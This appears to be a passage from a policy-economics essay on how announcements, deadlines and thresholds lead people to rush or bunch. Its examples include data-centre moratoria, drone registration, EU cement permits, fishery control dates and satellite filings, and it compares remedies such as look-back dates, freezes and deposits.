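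Local permit records give more direct evidence of a rush. In 2006 officials told residents of Boiling Spring Lakes, a small city in North Carolina, that they were mapping woodpecker habitat there. Landowners began applying to clear their plots as soon as they heard, according to Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006). *More on ESA-Induced Habitat Loss*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reports that the city issued 368 timber-cutting permits from February onwards, mostly to owners who feared regulation. Both outlets are critical of the Endangered Species Act, though a count of permits is less open to interpretation than an anecdote. The usual number of permits is missing, so the size of the increase is unknown.

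North Carolina landowners also rushed to drain wetlands. In early 1999, after state regulators proposed stricter limits, they drained 15 to 20 times the usual annual area in a few months, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite. If they had only brought forward drainage they already planned, their plans would have had to cover 15 to 20 years at the usual rate. Some may have planned that far ahead, but many probably drained land they had no immediate use for because they expected to lose the chance.

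A document confirming that land is free of restrictions can make the land more valuable. Near Austin, Texas, owners could get a letter stating that their land was unsuitable for the golden-cheeked warbler, another endangered bird. The Lueck and Michael draft reports that a letter could add as much as 25 per cent to a property's value. That gave owners a good reason to clear the trees before the survey.

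### The register that closed for good

On 19 May 1986 the United States closed its machine gun register to new private weapons. According to ATF, the federal firearms agency, a new law banned civilians from owning or transferring a machine gun unless someone had lawfully possessed it before that day. ATF's regulation *Transfer and possession of machine guns* requires the agency to deny applications for newer ones, except those for government bodies.

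Congressman William Hughes offered the ban as a last-minute amendment on 10 April 1986, according to AmmoLand (2026), a gun-rights website. The rest of the bill loosened gun rules and had strong support from gun owners. Anyone who wanted to register a machine gun before the ban had at most 39 days. The incentive was unusually strong, because a gun that a manufacturer finished and registered in early May could pass between private owners indefinitely, while an identical one finished in June could go only to the government. The registration also stayed with the gun when it was sold, so speculators could profit from registering guns. The EU chemicals law had tried to prevent this kind of speculation.

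There is little evidence of a rush in those weeks. Shea, who writes for a firearms trade magazine, recalls that the change came "at the last possible second", which suggests that few people had time to prepare. Establishing how many guns people registered would require monthly counts from before and after 10 April, not just a recollection.

Even with those counts, the excess-and-shortfall method would not work. Suppose makers normally registered 100 guns a month for private buyers, then registered 600 in the last month and none afterwards. The shortfall would match the excess of 500 within five months and keep growing for decades. The method would therefore count all 500 as registrations moved forward from later months. But the ban would cause the shortfall even without a rush, and some of the 500 may be guns that nobody would otherwise have made.

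There is more evidence about prices, mostly from people with an interest in them. We Like Shooting's *FOPA 1986 Explained*, a page for gun enthusiasts, claims that an M16 rifle that once cost $1,800 now sells for over $30,000. If the lower price dates from 1986, that is a rise of about 7.3 per cent a year over 40 years. Consumer prices have roughly tripled in that time, so the real value would have risen five- or sixfold. Closing the register probably explains much of the increase, because supply could no longer grow to meet demand. Manufacturers who could add guns to the register at cost had more to gain than buyers who paid the full $1,800. Owners of registered guns have little financial reason to want the register reopened.

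### Data centres and vested rights

In the year to May 2026, more than 100 US localities adopted moratoria on data-centre construction, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you* that by August most states had at least one city or county with a pause. In November, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). So developers have good reason to try to secure their projects before a local ban.

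Whether they succeed depends on vested rights, which let owners finish a project under the old law if they had reached a certain stage before the law changed. US states differ on which stage is enough, and a new law or moratorium can also set its own test, so each test encourages a different kind of rush.

| Stage that protects a project | Where it appears | What a developer can hurry |
|---|---|---|
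| Application submitted | Early draft in Oldham County, Kentucky | A form, even a poor one |
| Application complete | New York governor's order | Studies and documents, though the agency decides when they are enough |
| Project approved | Frederick County, Maryland | The official decision |
| Construction begun | New York legislature's bill | Clearing land and laying foundations |
| Money spent relying on a permit | Developer's claim in Chatham County, North Carolina | Contracts and work on the site |

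New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium that exempted large data centres if construction started on or before the day the governor signed the bill, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Suppose a year's delay would cost a developer $50 million, while starting the foundations early would cost an extra $3 million. Starting early is worth the money if the developer sees more than a 6 per cent chance that the governor will sign before the planned start date. Because only the governor controls when the bill is signed, it is safer to start at once.

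But on 14 July 2026, while the bill awaited her decision, the governor issued an executive order with a different test. The order spares applications that the state's environmental department had deemed complete before that day and puts other pending ones on hold, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). It exempts some uses, such as medical care and education, and does not apply to projects that need only local permits. Facilities Dive cites a legal analysis that found the order does not protect construction already under way. A developer that had laid foundations to satisfy the bill could therefore have to stop if its state application was incomplete. Developers also had no time to complete their applications, because the cut-off was the day the order was announced.

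Oldham County made a similar change before adopting its moratorium. An earlier draft exempted applications that developers had already submitted, but the final version did not, Troutman Pepper Locke reports. At least one developer had already applied. Frederick County's pause, which began on 1 July 2026, does not affect projects the county had already approved, according to News From The States.

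In Chatham County, ECO TIP West is suing over a moratorium that halted its planned 750-megawatt data centre. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* reports the company's allegation that it spent more than $11 million relying on a county zoning permit, and that this gave it a vested right. If vested rights depend on spending, developers have a reason to spend early and to count as much of their spending as possible. Courts can limit this by asking whether a developer relied on a permit in good faith or spent the money because it knew a ban was coming.

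These individual disputes show that developers have a lot at stake, but none of them establishes a surge in filings. Even a peak in applications just before a ban would not prove a rush, because a wave of projects can itself lead a county to impose the ban. *Texas county passes 1-year data center construction ban* (Lee, 2026) reports that Hill County was facing eight potential projects when it adopted its moratorium in May 2026, so applications there might have peaked just before the ban even if no developer had expected it. Showing a rush would require evidence that filings sped up after officials first proposed the moratorium, preferably compared with similar counties that did not propose one.

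A developer has since filed a $100 million lawsuit against Texas's first county-level moratorium, according to Napoli Shkolnik's *Data Center Bans & Moratoriums*. The developer argues that the county had no power to impose the pause and that it interfered with grid-connection approvals already in progress. If a pending approval protected a project from a moratorium, developers would have a reason to apply for grid connections before they had firm plans to build.

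Officials can also rush to approve projects before a pause begins. CRE Daily's *Texas Data Center Moratoriums Spread as Backlash Grows* reports that Fort Worth, Texas, approved a large data-centre project just after floating a 90-day moratorium. CRE Daily sees this as a sign of how much leverage large projects have. The city could equally have been trying to approve the project before the pause, or the decision may have been due that week anyway.

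## How thresholds change who files

A deadline gives firms a reason to act sooner. A threshold also gives firms near it a reason to shrink if crossing it costs them money, or to grow if crossing it brings them a benefit.

Take the profit formula from the fishing example, ae − e²/2, where e is the firm's activity and a is the level it would choose if there were no rule. At that level it earns a²/2. Now suppose a rule adds a fixed cost F, such as a yearly audit, for any firm with activity above a threshold T. A firm that prefers a level above T can pay F or shrink to T, where it earns aT − T²/2. By shrinking it gives up

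a²/2 − (aT − T²/2) = (a − T)²/2

The firm therefore shrinks if (a − T)²/2 is less than F, that is, if a exceeds the threshold by less than √(2F).

If F is €50, √(2F) is 10, so with a threshold of 100 units, every firm that would have chosen between 100 and 110 moves to 100. A firm that prefers 103 gives up €4.50 to save €50, and one that prefers 109 gives up €40.50. A firm that prefers 111 would lose €60.50 by moving, so it stays at 111 and pays the €50. Firms therefore bunch at 100, leaving a gap from there to 110. Doubling the gap to 20 units would require a cost four times as high, €200.

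If crossing the threshold brings a benefit, firms just below it expand. By the same calculation, a benefit of €50 leads every firm that would have chosen between 90 and 100 units to choose 100 instead. Firms again cluster at 100, but the gap is now below it. Real gaps are rarely empty, because some firms don't know about the rule and others can't adjust their size in small steps.

### The 250-gram drone

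The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened an online register for hobby drones on 21 December 2015. Its *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015) covered drones that weighed more than 250 grams at take-off, including anything attached to them. People who had already flown their drones had until 19 February 2016 to register. Anyone with a new drone had to register before its first outdoor flight.

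One $5 fee covered all of a hobbyist's drones for three years. To encourage quick filing, the FAA refunded it to people who registered in the first 30 days. Fortune (2015) reported that penalties could reach $27,500 in civil fines, and $250,000 in criminal fines with three years in prison.

| Date | Owners registered | Average per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2015 | 137,705 | 12,500 |
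| 6 January 2016 | 181,000 | 7,200 |
| About 20 January (refund ends) | Nearly 300,000 | 8,500 |
| About 8 February | 330,000 | 1,600 |
| March | Over 408,000 | About 2,100, if the count dates from mid-March |

The year-end count comes from the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2022) and the next count from The Washington Times (2016). State Aviation Journal's *FAA Registered Nearly 300,000 UAS Owners During First 30 Days* gives the total for the free month. The last two come from *2016 Sales Forecast*, by Garvey, McMillin and Salerno, and from Open Legal Blog Archive (2016).

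Registrations fell by about 80 per cent once the refund ended, although the legal deadline was still a month away. Some of the early filings came from new owners registering Christmas presents. But the daily rate was higher in the two weeks before the refund ended than in the first days of January, so people were probably hurrying to save $5. The legal deadline seems to have had less effect, though these counts would not show a short peak around 19 February.

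Most of these people would have had to register anyway, so the refund mainly changed when they filed. Garvey and colleagues cite a trade association's forecast that Americans would buy 1 million drones above the weight limit in 2016, up 145 per cent on 2015 and 230 per cent on 2014. That implies sales of about 410,000 in 2015 and 300,000 in 2014, so there were probably enough owners to account for all the early registrations.

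Manufacturers took longer to respond. The FAA had announced registration in October 2015, but it published the final rule only five days before the start date, which left no time to design a lighter drone. In October 2019 the Chinese manufacturer DJI released the Mavic Mini, which weighs 249 grams. Murison (2019) wrote in *DJI's Mavic Mini is So Small You Don't Have to Register It* that DJI had deliberately designed it to fit under the registration limit. By then the limit also looked more permanent, because Congress had restored the register in December 2017 after a court suspended it that May.

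The drone had to be light to stay under the limit, and DroneDJ (2019) reported that DJI left out many features to save weight. Two openings on the front looked like obstacle sensors but were not, according to the same report. In Japan, where the limit was 200 grams, DJI sold a version with a battery 50 grams lighter, according to iFixit's *DJI Mavic Mini*. The Japanese model is the best evidence that DJI was designing for the threshold, because a general wish for small drones would not explain why the weight changed with the local rule.

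A manufacturer may find it worthwhile to redesign a drone to spare each buyer a $5 fee, because the effect adds up over all its buyers. If having to register made 500,000 customers each willing to pay $5 less, DJI would lose $2.5 million, which could pay for a lot of redesign. The same model also didn't need to be registered in Canada or the UK.

Import figures are weaker evidence of bunching. According to the FAA (2025), drones of 250 grams or less made up around three-quarters of US drone imports in 2022 and 2023. Many were presumably cheap models that would have been light under any rule, and US customs began to count them separately only in 2022. Measuring bunching would require sales data by weight, in steps of a few grams, from before and after the rule.

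### Cement plants that raised their output

In the EU carbon market, output thresholds led cement companies to produce more. Free permits had been based on past output, so a plant could keep collecting them after it had almost stopped production. To limit this, the EU tied each plant's free permits for 2013 to its output in 2012. A plant kept all of them if its output was at least 50 per cent of its historical level. It received half if output was between 25 and 50 per cent, a quarter if between 10 and 25 per cent, and none below that.

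Branger, Ponssard and colleagues (2015), in *EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds*, give the example of a plant with a historical level of 1 million tonnes that expects to make 400,000. If it makes another 100,000 tonnes, it reaches 50 per cent of its historical level and keeps permits worth €2.9 million that it would otherwise lose. The extra production uses up permits worth about €0.64 million. The plant therefore gains if, apart from the permits, it loses less than about €2.26 million, or nearly €23 a tonne, on making and disposing of the extra tonnes.

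The study covered 246 plants that make clinker, the material ground and blended to make cement. Clinker production causes most of the industry's carbon emissions. The output of individual plants is not public, so the study inferred it from their reported emissions, which closely follow production. It then estimated what each plant would have made in 2012 without the thresholds. It based these estimates on the past relationship between a plant's output and national cement consumption, economic growth and plant features such as size and coastal location. It ran 10,000 simulations to see how uncertain the estimates were.

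| Area | Estimated clinker output without the thresholds (million tonnes) | Actual output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries where demand had collapsed | 47.2 | 54.4 | +15% |
| of which Spain | 12.4 | 16.0 | +28% |
| of which Greece | 3.6 | 5.6 | +56% |
| Other countries | 80.2 | 79.4 | −1% |
| All | 127.4 | 133.8 | +5% |

The overall increase was 6.4 million tonnes (95 per cent range 2.3 to 10.2 million), which added about 5.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The small fall in the other countries could easily be due to chance. Most of their plants were already well above 50 per cent, so they had nothing to gain by expanding.

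In the countries with collapsed demand, the thresholds should have reduced the free permits of 50 plants, but only 20 lost any. Companies exported more clinker, much of it to Africa and Latin America, and used more of it in their cement instead of cheaper ingredients such as slag. They also moved production between their own plants. One Portuguese company raised production at one plant from 34 to 64 per cent of its historical level, while production at its other two plants fell from 55 to 51 per cent and from 71 to 60 per cent.

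The estimate depends on the assumption that the thresholds did not change how much cement people bought or at what price. Branger and colleagues defend this with interviews in which executives described the practice, but acknowledge that it might not hold at a higher carbon price. The clustering of plants just above 25 and 50 per cent in 2012 is harder to explain in other ways. It occurred mainly in the countries where demand had collapsed, and it does not appear in the estimates without the thresholds.

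The journal version, by Branger, Ponssard and colleagues (2015), finds that the thresholds reduced free permits by only 4 per cent, whereas making permits proportional to recent output would have reduced them by 32 per cent.

### One firm under different measuring rules

A rule also has to state when and how the authority measures size. Suppose a government announces on 1 January 2030 that firms above 100 units will have duties in 2031 that cost €50. A firm prefers to run at 106 units and did so in each of the past three years. As before, running d units below its preferred level for a year costs it d²/2.

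| What the authority measures | What the firm must do to count as 100 | Cost to the firm | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size on 31 December 2030 | Run at 100 for one day | €0.05 | Shrinks for a day |
| Average size in 2030 | Run at 100 all year | €18 | Shrinks for a year |
| Average size from 2028 to 2030 | Run at 88 in 2030 | €162 | Stays at 106 and pays €50 |
| Average size from 2027 to 2029 | Nothing it can do now | – | Stays at 106 and pays €50 |

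Measuring on a single known day makes the threshold much easier to avoid. If stopping and restarting machines is free, even a firm that prefers 290 units gains by dropping to 100 for the day, because it loses only 1/365 of what it would lose over a year. A yearly measure, like the tonnage bands in the EU chemicals law, restores the 10-unit range. An average that includes past years narrows the range further, because the firm has to offset years it can no longer change.

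The cement rule combined two of these measures. The historical level was a company's median output for 2005 to 2008 or for 2009 to 2010, whichever was higher. When the EU adopted the rule in 2011, companies could no longer change their output for those years. But they had to compare the historical level with their output in 2012 alone, which they could still change.

A cumulative rule adds up a firm's activity and never resets. Suppose the duties begin when a firm's total since 1 January 2030 passes 300 units, and then cost €50 a year. At 106 units a year, the firm passes 300 around the end of October 2032. Slowing to 100 units a year would delay the duties by only two months, saving about €8.50 but costing the firm €54 over the three years. The firm therefore has no reason to slow down, and it could stay below the threshold permanently only by stopping the activity altogether.

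Bunching is possible again when the rule counts each project separately, as AI laws do with thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 operations for training a model. A developer can plan a project that ends just below the threshold, then begin another with a new count. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on what counts as a new project.

The firm with 106 units could also split into two companies of 53, both well below the threshold if the authority measures each company separately. This is worthwhile if the legal work costs less than the €18 the firm would lose by shrinking for a year. If the authority adds together companies with the same owner, the total is still 106 and the firm gains nothing by splitting.

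When crossing a threshold brings a benefit, counting each site separately encourages firms to move activity to the sites where it earns most. The EU measured each cement plant separately, so the Portuguese company could gain by moving output between plants. If the EU had counted the company's plants together, the company could have gained only by raising its total output.

Counting affiliates together can make it harder for a firm to know whether it is above a threshold. A company with 60 units is clearly below a 100-unit threshold by itself, but it may not know the size of every other company its parent owns, or which ones the authority will include.

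### Clear and unclear thresholds

When firms cannot tell which side of a threshold they are on, more of them have a reason to file just in case. Suppose the threshold is 100 units and the authority's count may differ from the firm's own by up to 10 units in either direction, with every error equally likely. A firm at 95 units then has a 25 per cent chance of being counted as above 100. If a form costs €1, commits the firm to nothing and protects it from a €500 loss, the firm should file. So should nearly every firm above 90. If the count were exact, firms at or below 100 would not need to file.

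The same uncertainty makes shrinking less attractive. The firm that prefers 106 now has an 80 per cent chance of being counted as above the line. Cutting to 100 would lower this only to 50 per cent, saving an expected €15 at a cost of €18. To be sure of staying below, the firm would have to cut to 90, at a cost of €128. It does best by cutting slightly, to 103.5. Firms of different sizes cut by similar amounts, so they do not cluster at 100.

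The FAA preferred a clear threshold for drone registration. People had proposed exemptions based on whether a drone had a camera or GPS, how high it could fly, or whether it was homemade. One objection was that a new battery or propeller can change a drone's performance, so owners would not know when they had to register again. The task force that advised the FAA chose weight alone because it was easy to understand, which would encourage compliance. It set the limit at 250 grams, based on an estimate that a drone of that weight would kill someone on the ground less than once in 20 million flight hours.

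Even a weight limit can be unclear near the cutoff. The FAA's rule gives the limit as both 250 grams and 0.55 pounds, which is about 249.5 grams, so almost anything an owner attaches to a 249-gram drone could put it over.

The evidence that clear thresholds cause bunching is stronger than the evidence that unclear ones cause protective registration. Besides the drone and cement plant cases, a 2012 study by Sallee and Slemrod, cited by Branger and colleagues, found that carmakers manipulated fuel-economy ratings to get better treatment under a US tax with similar steps. None of these studies compares a clear and an unclear version of the same rule, which a proper test of the trade-off would require.

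The drone register contains only weak evidence of protective filing. The FAA notes that some registrations have no drone attached, but does not say how many. About 1.61 million owners had registered by the end of 2024, and the FAA's lower estimate of the active fleet was about 455,000 drones. Most of the difference probably comes from people who lost interest or let their registration lapse, some of whom may still be flying.

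The EU chemicals filings fit the argument better, but filing was free, so companies might have filed for almost anything even if the rules had been clear. In Illinois, uncertainty about which guns the law covered seems to have led some owners not to file at all.

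## Ways to set dates and conditions that limit a rush

The EU charged nothing for its chemicals form, and owners of surf clam boats could still earn quota during the talks. In both cases, a different choice by the authority would have made early action less rewarding. Governments have several tools for this, but most either encourage a different kind of rush or burden people who had no part in one.

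### Control dates in US fisheries

A control date is a look-back date for fishing. When one of the eight regional councils that plan US fisheries begins to consider limiting access, the government announces a date after which new boats and extra catches may not count toward future access. Fishers then have much less reason to fish harder just to build up a catch record.

The date can be the day of the notice or earlier. A notice in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, used its own publication date. It also told fishers to find and keep their records, which should make later claims about past catch easier to check. NOAA Fisheries' *Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Establish a Control Date* (2025), published on 25 August, used the earlier date of 11 February for boats that take paying anglers out for summer flounder, bluefish and two other species. Someone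 who first heard of the date in August could do nothing to qualify, although people who followed the council's meetings may have known sooner.

The Pacific whiting fishery shows how long such a date may have to last. Boats with permits used to race for fish from the opening day until the fleet reached the year's limit. In January 2004 the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS), which approves the councils' plans, announced that individual quotas might replace the race, and that catches after 6 November 2003 might not count towards them. The council took more than five years to work out the details, and the quotas began on 1 January 2011. Fishing boats' quotas still depended on catches up to 2003, and onshore processors' quotas on activity up to 2004.

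A fishing company and a processor that had been much busier in the years just before 2010 sued. In 2011 a lower court found that NMFS had not properly explained why the two dates differed. The council then considered periods running up to 2007 and 2010, heard more than seven hours of public testimony and kept the original dates. The appeals court upheld that decision in *Pacific Dawn v. Pritzker* (2016). Judge Ikuta's opinion gives the agency's two reasons for keeping the old dates. If the agency often announced control dates and then abandoned them, fishers would treat each new one as a signal to catch more. Dropping this one would also reward people who had fished speculatively at the expense of those who had heeded it.

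The formula for fishing in expectation of quotas supports the agency's first reason. The firm in that example does best at 100 units and would earn permits worth €20 for each extra unit if quotas were introduced. While it sees a one-in-ten chance of quotas, it runs at 101.8 units. When the agency announces a control date, the firm learns that officials are planning quotas, which might raise the chance to one in two. If the firm is sure that the agency will keep to the date, it goes back to 100 units. If it sees a chance *a* that the agency will drop the date and count later catches, it expands beyond 100 by 0.9 × 0.5 × *a* × 20, or 9*a* units. When *a* is above 20 per cent, this is more than 1.8 units, so the control date makes the firm fish more than it did before.

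Delay can weaken a control date too. The National Marine Fisheries Service (1996) announced a control date of 9 September 1996 for newcomers to the fisheries for silver hake, red hake and two other species. The agency's *Fisheries of the Northeastern United States* (2006) reaffirmed a control date for what appears to be largely the same fishery. Its *Control Date To Limit Excessive Accumulation of Control, Qualifying Landings History* (2012) announced another and again said only that the council might use it. After 16 years of such notices, a fisher could reasonably doubt that any of the dates would ever matter.

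It is hard to say whether control dates reduce fishing. The companies in the whiting case grew after their control date, perhaps for ordinary commercial reasons or because they hoped the agency would give way. To find out, researchers would need to compare catches before and after a notice with catches in a similar fishery that had no notice, as Brandt did with clams and quahogs.

### Fishers who missed the qualifying years

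The main objection to a look-back date is that it can exclude people who depend on an activity and reward others who have left it. In the whiting case, Pacific Dawn (2014) argued in its brief that quota had gone to holders of unused permits at the expense of current fishers. According to Courthouse News, the company complained that 34 permits belonged to businesses that had left the fishery in 2003. The court answered that NMFS had considered this and was entitled to give more weight to discouraging extra fishing.

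Cutoff dates can have arbitrary results for individuals, as an earlier dispute over halibut and sablefish quotas in Alaska shows. The government issued the final rule in November 1993. Boat owners and lessees received a share only if their boats had landed either fish in 1988, 1989 or 1990. The size of the share depended on their highest landings from 1984 to 1990 for halibut and from 1985 to 1990 for sablefish.

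One plaintiff had fished for halibut in 1975, from 1977 to 1987 and again in 1992, but had fished for salmon elsewhere during the three qualifying years. The plaintiff received nothing, while someone who had last fished for halibut in 1988 received a share. Judge Kleinfeld (1996), in *Alliance Against IFQs v. Brown*, called the case "troubling and difficult" but upheld the rule. Federal law required officials to take "present participation" into account, and the challengers argued that 1990 was not the present. The judge was persuaded that counting later years would have led people to fish and buy boats just to obtain quota, in a fishery that already had too many boats.

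The government made the same argument in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* (1997), filed when the challengers asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. It said that officials had to consider present participation but did not have to base the shares on it, and noted that the challengers accepted the need for some cut-off date. The council had submitted its plan in October 1992, so counting catches from 1992 and 1993 would have given fishers a year or more to improve their records.

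This is a good reason not to count catches after 1990, but it does not justify the three-year test. The government could have accepted a landing in any year from 1984 to 1990 without giving anyone a reason to fish more in 1992, and the halibut fisher would have qualified. A wider window does give more quota to people who have since stopped fishing. But *Appendix III*, from Alaska's Commercial Fisheries Entry Commission, tabulates people who received quota for an area even under the three-year test and had no recorded participation there from 1991 to 1994. Fishers who received no quota could buy it from such owners, although others had received theirs free.

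### When people expect to be measured

*Allocation and Uncertainty* (Nash, 2009) gives the general argument for look-back dates, or "retrospective allocation", which divides rights according to what people did before they could be certain it would count. The US market in sulphur dioxide permits, which Congress created in 1990, allocated permits using each power plant's average fuel consumption from 1985 to 1987, so a company that heard of the plan in 1990 could not gain permits by burning more coal. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, measured most countries' cuts from their 1990 emissions.

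Nash warns that look-back dates work less well each time they are used. The first few take people by surprise, but later ones may not, and large companies with good lawyers will probably be the first to anticipate them. Those who expect a look-back date can increase their fishing or pollution well before any announcement, and can lobby for the measuring period that suits them.

Nash's remedy is "constrained randomness". Officials choose among several reasonable ways of measuring past activity, and nobody can predict which one they will use. One fishery might count the three years just before its scheme, while another might count a five-year period that ended three years before its scheme. Nash compares this with a teacher who does not reveal which topics will be in an exam. The criteria still have to reward useful activity, and he would not vary which groups can qualify, such as boat owners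 or crew.

Nash argues that counting fewer years makes it more expensive for people to prepare for every possibility. This is clearly right when the counted years determine only whether someone qualifies. Suppose an owner must have fished in at least one counted year out of ten, but doesn't know which years will count. If seven years count, fishing in any four guarantees that the owner qualifies, because only three years don't count. If three years count, the owner has to fish in eight.

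Randomness helps less when the counted years decide the size of a share. Suppose each unit of average catch over three counted years earns quota worth €60. If the 100-unit firm knows that the next three years will count, an extra unit in any of them raises its average by a third of a unit and earns €20. Ignoring interest, the firm catches 120 units a year for three years, or 60 extra units in total. If the government will instead draw three of the next ten years by lot, an extra unit in any year has a 30 per cent chance of earning €20, so it is worth €6. The firm then catches 106 units a year for ten years, which is again 60 extra units in total.

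If seven of the ten years are already over when the firm learns of the plan, it can add 6 units a year in only the remaining three, or 18 in total. So most of the protection comes from counting years that have passed, and randomness mainly spreads the remaining extra fishing more thinly. Drawing the period by lot in public could still reduce the lobbying, as long as officials agreed on the list of possible periods beforehand.

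Costello and Grainger doubt that look-back dates still work, because they think users of almost any unregulated resource have some idea that a market might come. Grainger says in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The benefits of flipping environmental market rules* (2023) that environmental markets are now too familiar to surprise participants. Many industries also lack measurements of past activity, and governments often ignore the advice to use look-back dates, as the EU's carbon market suggests.

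A look-back date does not require complete surprise, so the first doubt is weaker than it sounds. The firm expanded by 1.8 units when it saw a one-in-ten chance of quotas and by 9 units when it saw a one-in-two chance. Ending the measuring period while the chance still looks small therefore avoids most of the extra fishing. Missing records are a harder problem, and reverse-grandfathering, their own proposal, has the same problem.

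### Freezing the activity while officials write the rules

A look-back date removes the reward for building up a record, but it doesn't stop people who want to finish a project under the old rules. An interim freeze does, because it blocks new projects until the permanent rules are ready.

Nash cites David Dana, a law professor who studied why landowners build early. Almost any owner of undeveloped land in the US knows that restrictions may come one day. Years often pass between the first serious proposal for a rule and its adoption, and new rules rarely apply to finished buildings, so an owner can avoid the risk by building at once.

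The US Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). Building around Lake Tahoe, on the California-Nevada border, was sending soil and nutrients into its unusually clear water. The planning agency stopped nearly all construction on the most sensitive land for 32 months, from 1981 to 1984, while it prepared a regional plan. Landowners argued that even a temporary ban on all use of their land automatically entitled them to compensation.

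The court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Stevens reasoned that if governments had to pay for every pause, they might rush their planning or abandon pauses. Owners would then have a reason to build quickly before a plan was in place, which would produce badly planned growth. The court relied on this logic and did not need an estimate of how much faster people would have built around the lake.

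The strongest objection to a freeze is that it also stops harmless projects. Suppose a one-year freeze delays 40 harmless buildings at a cost of €100,000 each, and prevents ten others that would each do €300,000 of damage. The freeze costs €4 million and saves €3 million, so the public would be better off without it. If officials can exempt 20 of the harmless buildings, the cost falls to €2 million and the freeze is worthwhile. Temporary freezes can also last too long. The Supreme Court said that freezes longer than a year deserve special scepticism, but it did not set a limit.

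Announcing a freeze in advance can itself cause a rush. New York's governor avoided this by making her data-centre order effective on the day she announced it. A council that has to debate a freeze in public for two months can avoid a rush only by deciding that applications filed during the debate will not count.

### Giving less notice

Shorter notice leaves less time to finish a project under the old rules. A developer that needs 90 days for a training run cannot fit one into 60 days' notice, unless the rule exempts runs that start before the deadline. A nearly ready merger can still go through before the rules change, but one planned for the following year probably cannot.

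Short notice does little to limit a rush when filing is cheap and quick. If a firm can complete a €20 form in half an hour, a week is enough time to file. Short notice can also overload the office's website. If 1,000 firms have five days to file instead of 100 days, the office receives an average of 200 forms a day instead of 10, and the site is more likely to fail.

Firms also need time to buy equipment, train staff and find a qualified tester. A firm that cannot do this by the start date has to stop work or break the law. The FAA gave drone owners only five days between the final rule and the start of registration. That was tolerable because registering took a few minutes and existing owners had two more months, but five days would have been far too short for a rule that required a new factory.

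The best way to limit a rush is to separate the cut-off date for special treatment from the date the duties begin. The government can set the cut-off on the day of the announcement and start the duties a year later. Firms then have time to prepare, but new activity during that year gets no special treatment. Firms can still use the year to do things the new rule will forbid, so this approach suits rules that divide up rights better than rules that ban or restrict something.

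Another version applies the new law from the day someone first proposes it. Nash mentions that Kyle Logue, a tax scholar, suggested this for tax changes, because taxpayers otherwise invest heavily in an asset just before it loses its tax advantage. But many proposals fail. Of the federal rule proposals that Chang and colleagues tracked to an outcome, 30 per cent never became rules. Investors would have to act as if each bill might already be law, and some would give up good projects because of bills that never passed.

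### Deposits and minimum content

A fee for each filing raises c in the filing inequality, but it charges a serious applicant as much as a speculative one. A deposit avoids this if the authority returns it once the firm uses the registration. A firm that uses it with probability p then expects to lose (1 − p)D, where D is the deposit. It stops filing when

D > (pL + v − c)/(1 − p)

The form costs €20 to fill in and protects against a €50,000 loss. If v is ignored, a firm with a 1 per cent chance of needing the registration stops filing once the deposit is above about €485, while a firm with a 50 per cent chance would still file with a deposit of almost €50,000. A €500 deposit would therefore deter the company with 1,000 doubtful products, but a firm that is certain to use its registration would lose only the interest on €500.

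Small firms may still struggle to find the money, particularly if the authority keeps it for years. The authority could make the first few filings free and charge a deposit for each one after that. Ten free filings would cover most small businesses, but a company filing for a whole inventory of 100,000 chemicals would still have had to deposit about €50 million at €500 each. The authority would have to count affiliated companies together, or a large company could create a hundred subsidiaries and claim 1,000 free filings.

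Deposits also give firms a reason to use registrations they no longer want. If a token sale costs €100 and releases a €500 deposit, a firm will make the sale. The authority could refund most of the deposit to any firm that withdraws early, which would also clear unwanted registrations from the list.

Minimum content requirements make applicants show that they have something to register. Their effect depends on how much work each additional filing takes. An e-cigarette application was expensive to prepare, but software could copy it across thousands of variants. A photograph, a sales invoice or a serial number for each product would have been harder to copy and easy for a genuine seller to provide. Such requirements exclude products that nobody has sold yet, so they suit a scheme that protects existing activity.

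Drone registrations dropped once the FAA stopped refunding its $5 fee, which suggests that even a small fee can change when people file. The free chemicals form attracted millions of filings and New York's $5,000 virtual-currency application only 22, but the two schemes differed in so many other ways that the fee may explain little of the gap.

### Satellites that exist only on paper

With milestones, people can file early but lose rights they do not use. The best-known example comes from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies. Satellites that use the same frequencies can interfere with each other, so governments file their operators' plans with the ITU. An operator with an earlier filing generally has priority, and operators that file later have to avoid interfering with its satellites. This encourages filings for satellites that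 operators may never build, which the industry calls paper satellites.

The ITU gives an operator seven years from its filing to begin using the frequencies. One working satellite could be enough to secure the rights for a constellation of hundreds or thousands of satellites that work together in low or medium orbits. In 2019 a conference of member states therefore added milestones for the frequency bands that large constellations mainly use.

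| Time after the seven-year period ends | Share of the constellation in orbit | If the operator has fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10% | Limit falls to ten times the number in orbit |
| 5 years | 50% | Limit falls to twice the number in orbit |
| 7 years | 100% | Limit falls to the number in orbit |

If an operator files for 1,000 satellites and has 60 in orbit at the first milestone, its limit falls to 600. If it has 200 at the second, the limit falls to 400, and if it has 350 at the last, it keeps rights for those 350. The operator loses rights only to satellites it has not launched, which answers much of the objection that milestones punish honest companies for a failed launch or a late investor. However, a company that is a year late can still lose rights to satellites it intended to launch.

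The milestones do less to discourage filing. In 2021, two years after the conference agreed them, Rwanda filed for about 327,000 satellites. An operator can hold its place for nine years before it must have 10 per cent of its satellites in orbit, and a filing costs very little compared with a satellite. If a place in the queue is worth €1 million a year to a firm that wants the option to launch later, nine years are worth up to €9 million, even if the firm never launches more than the first satellite. An earlier first milestone, or a deposit that falls as satellites reach orbit, would reduce that value.

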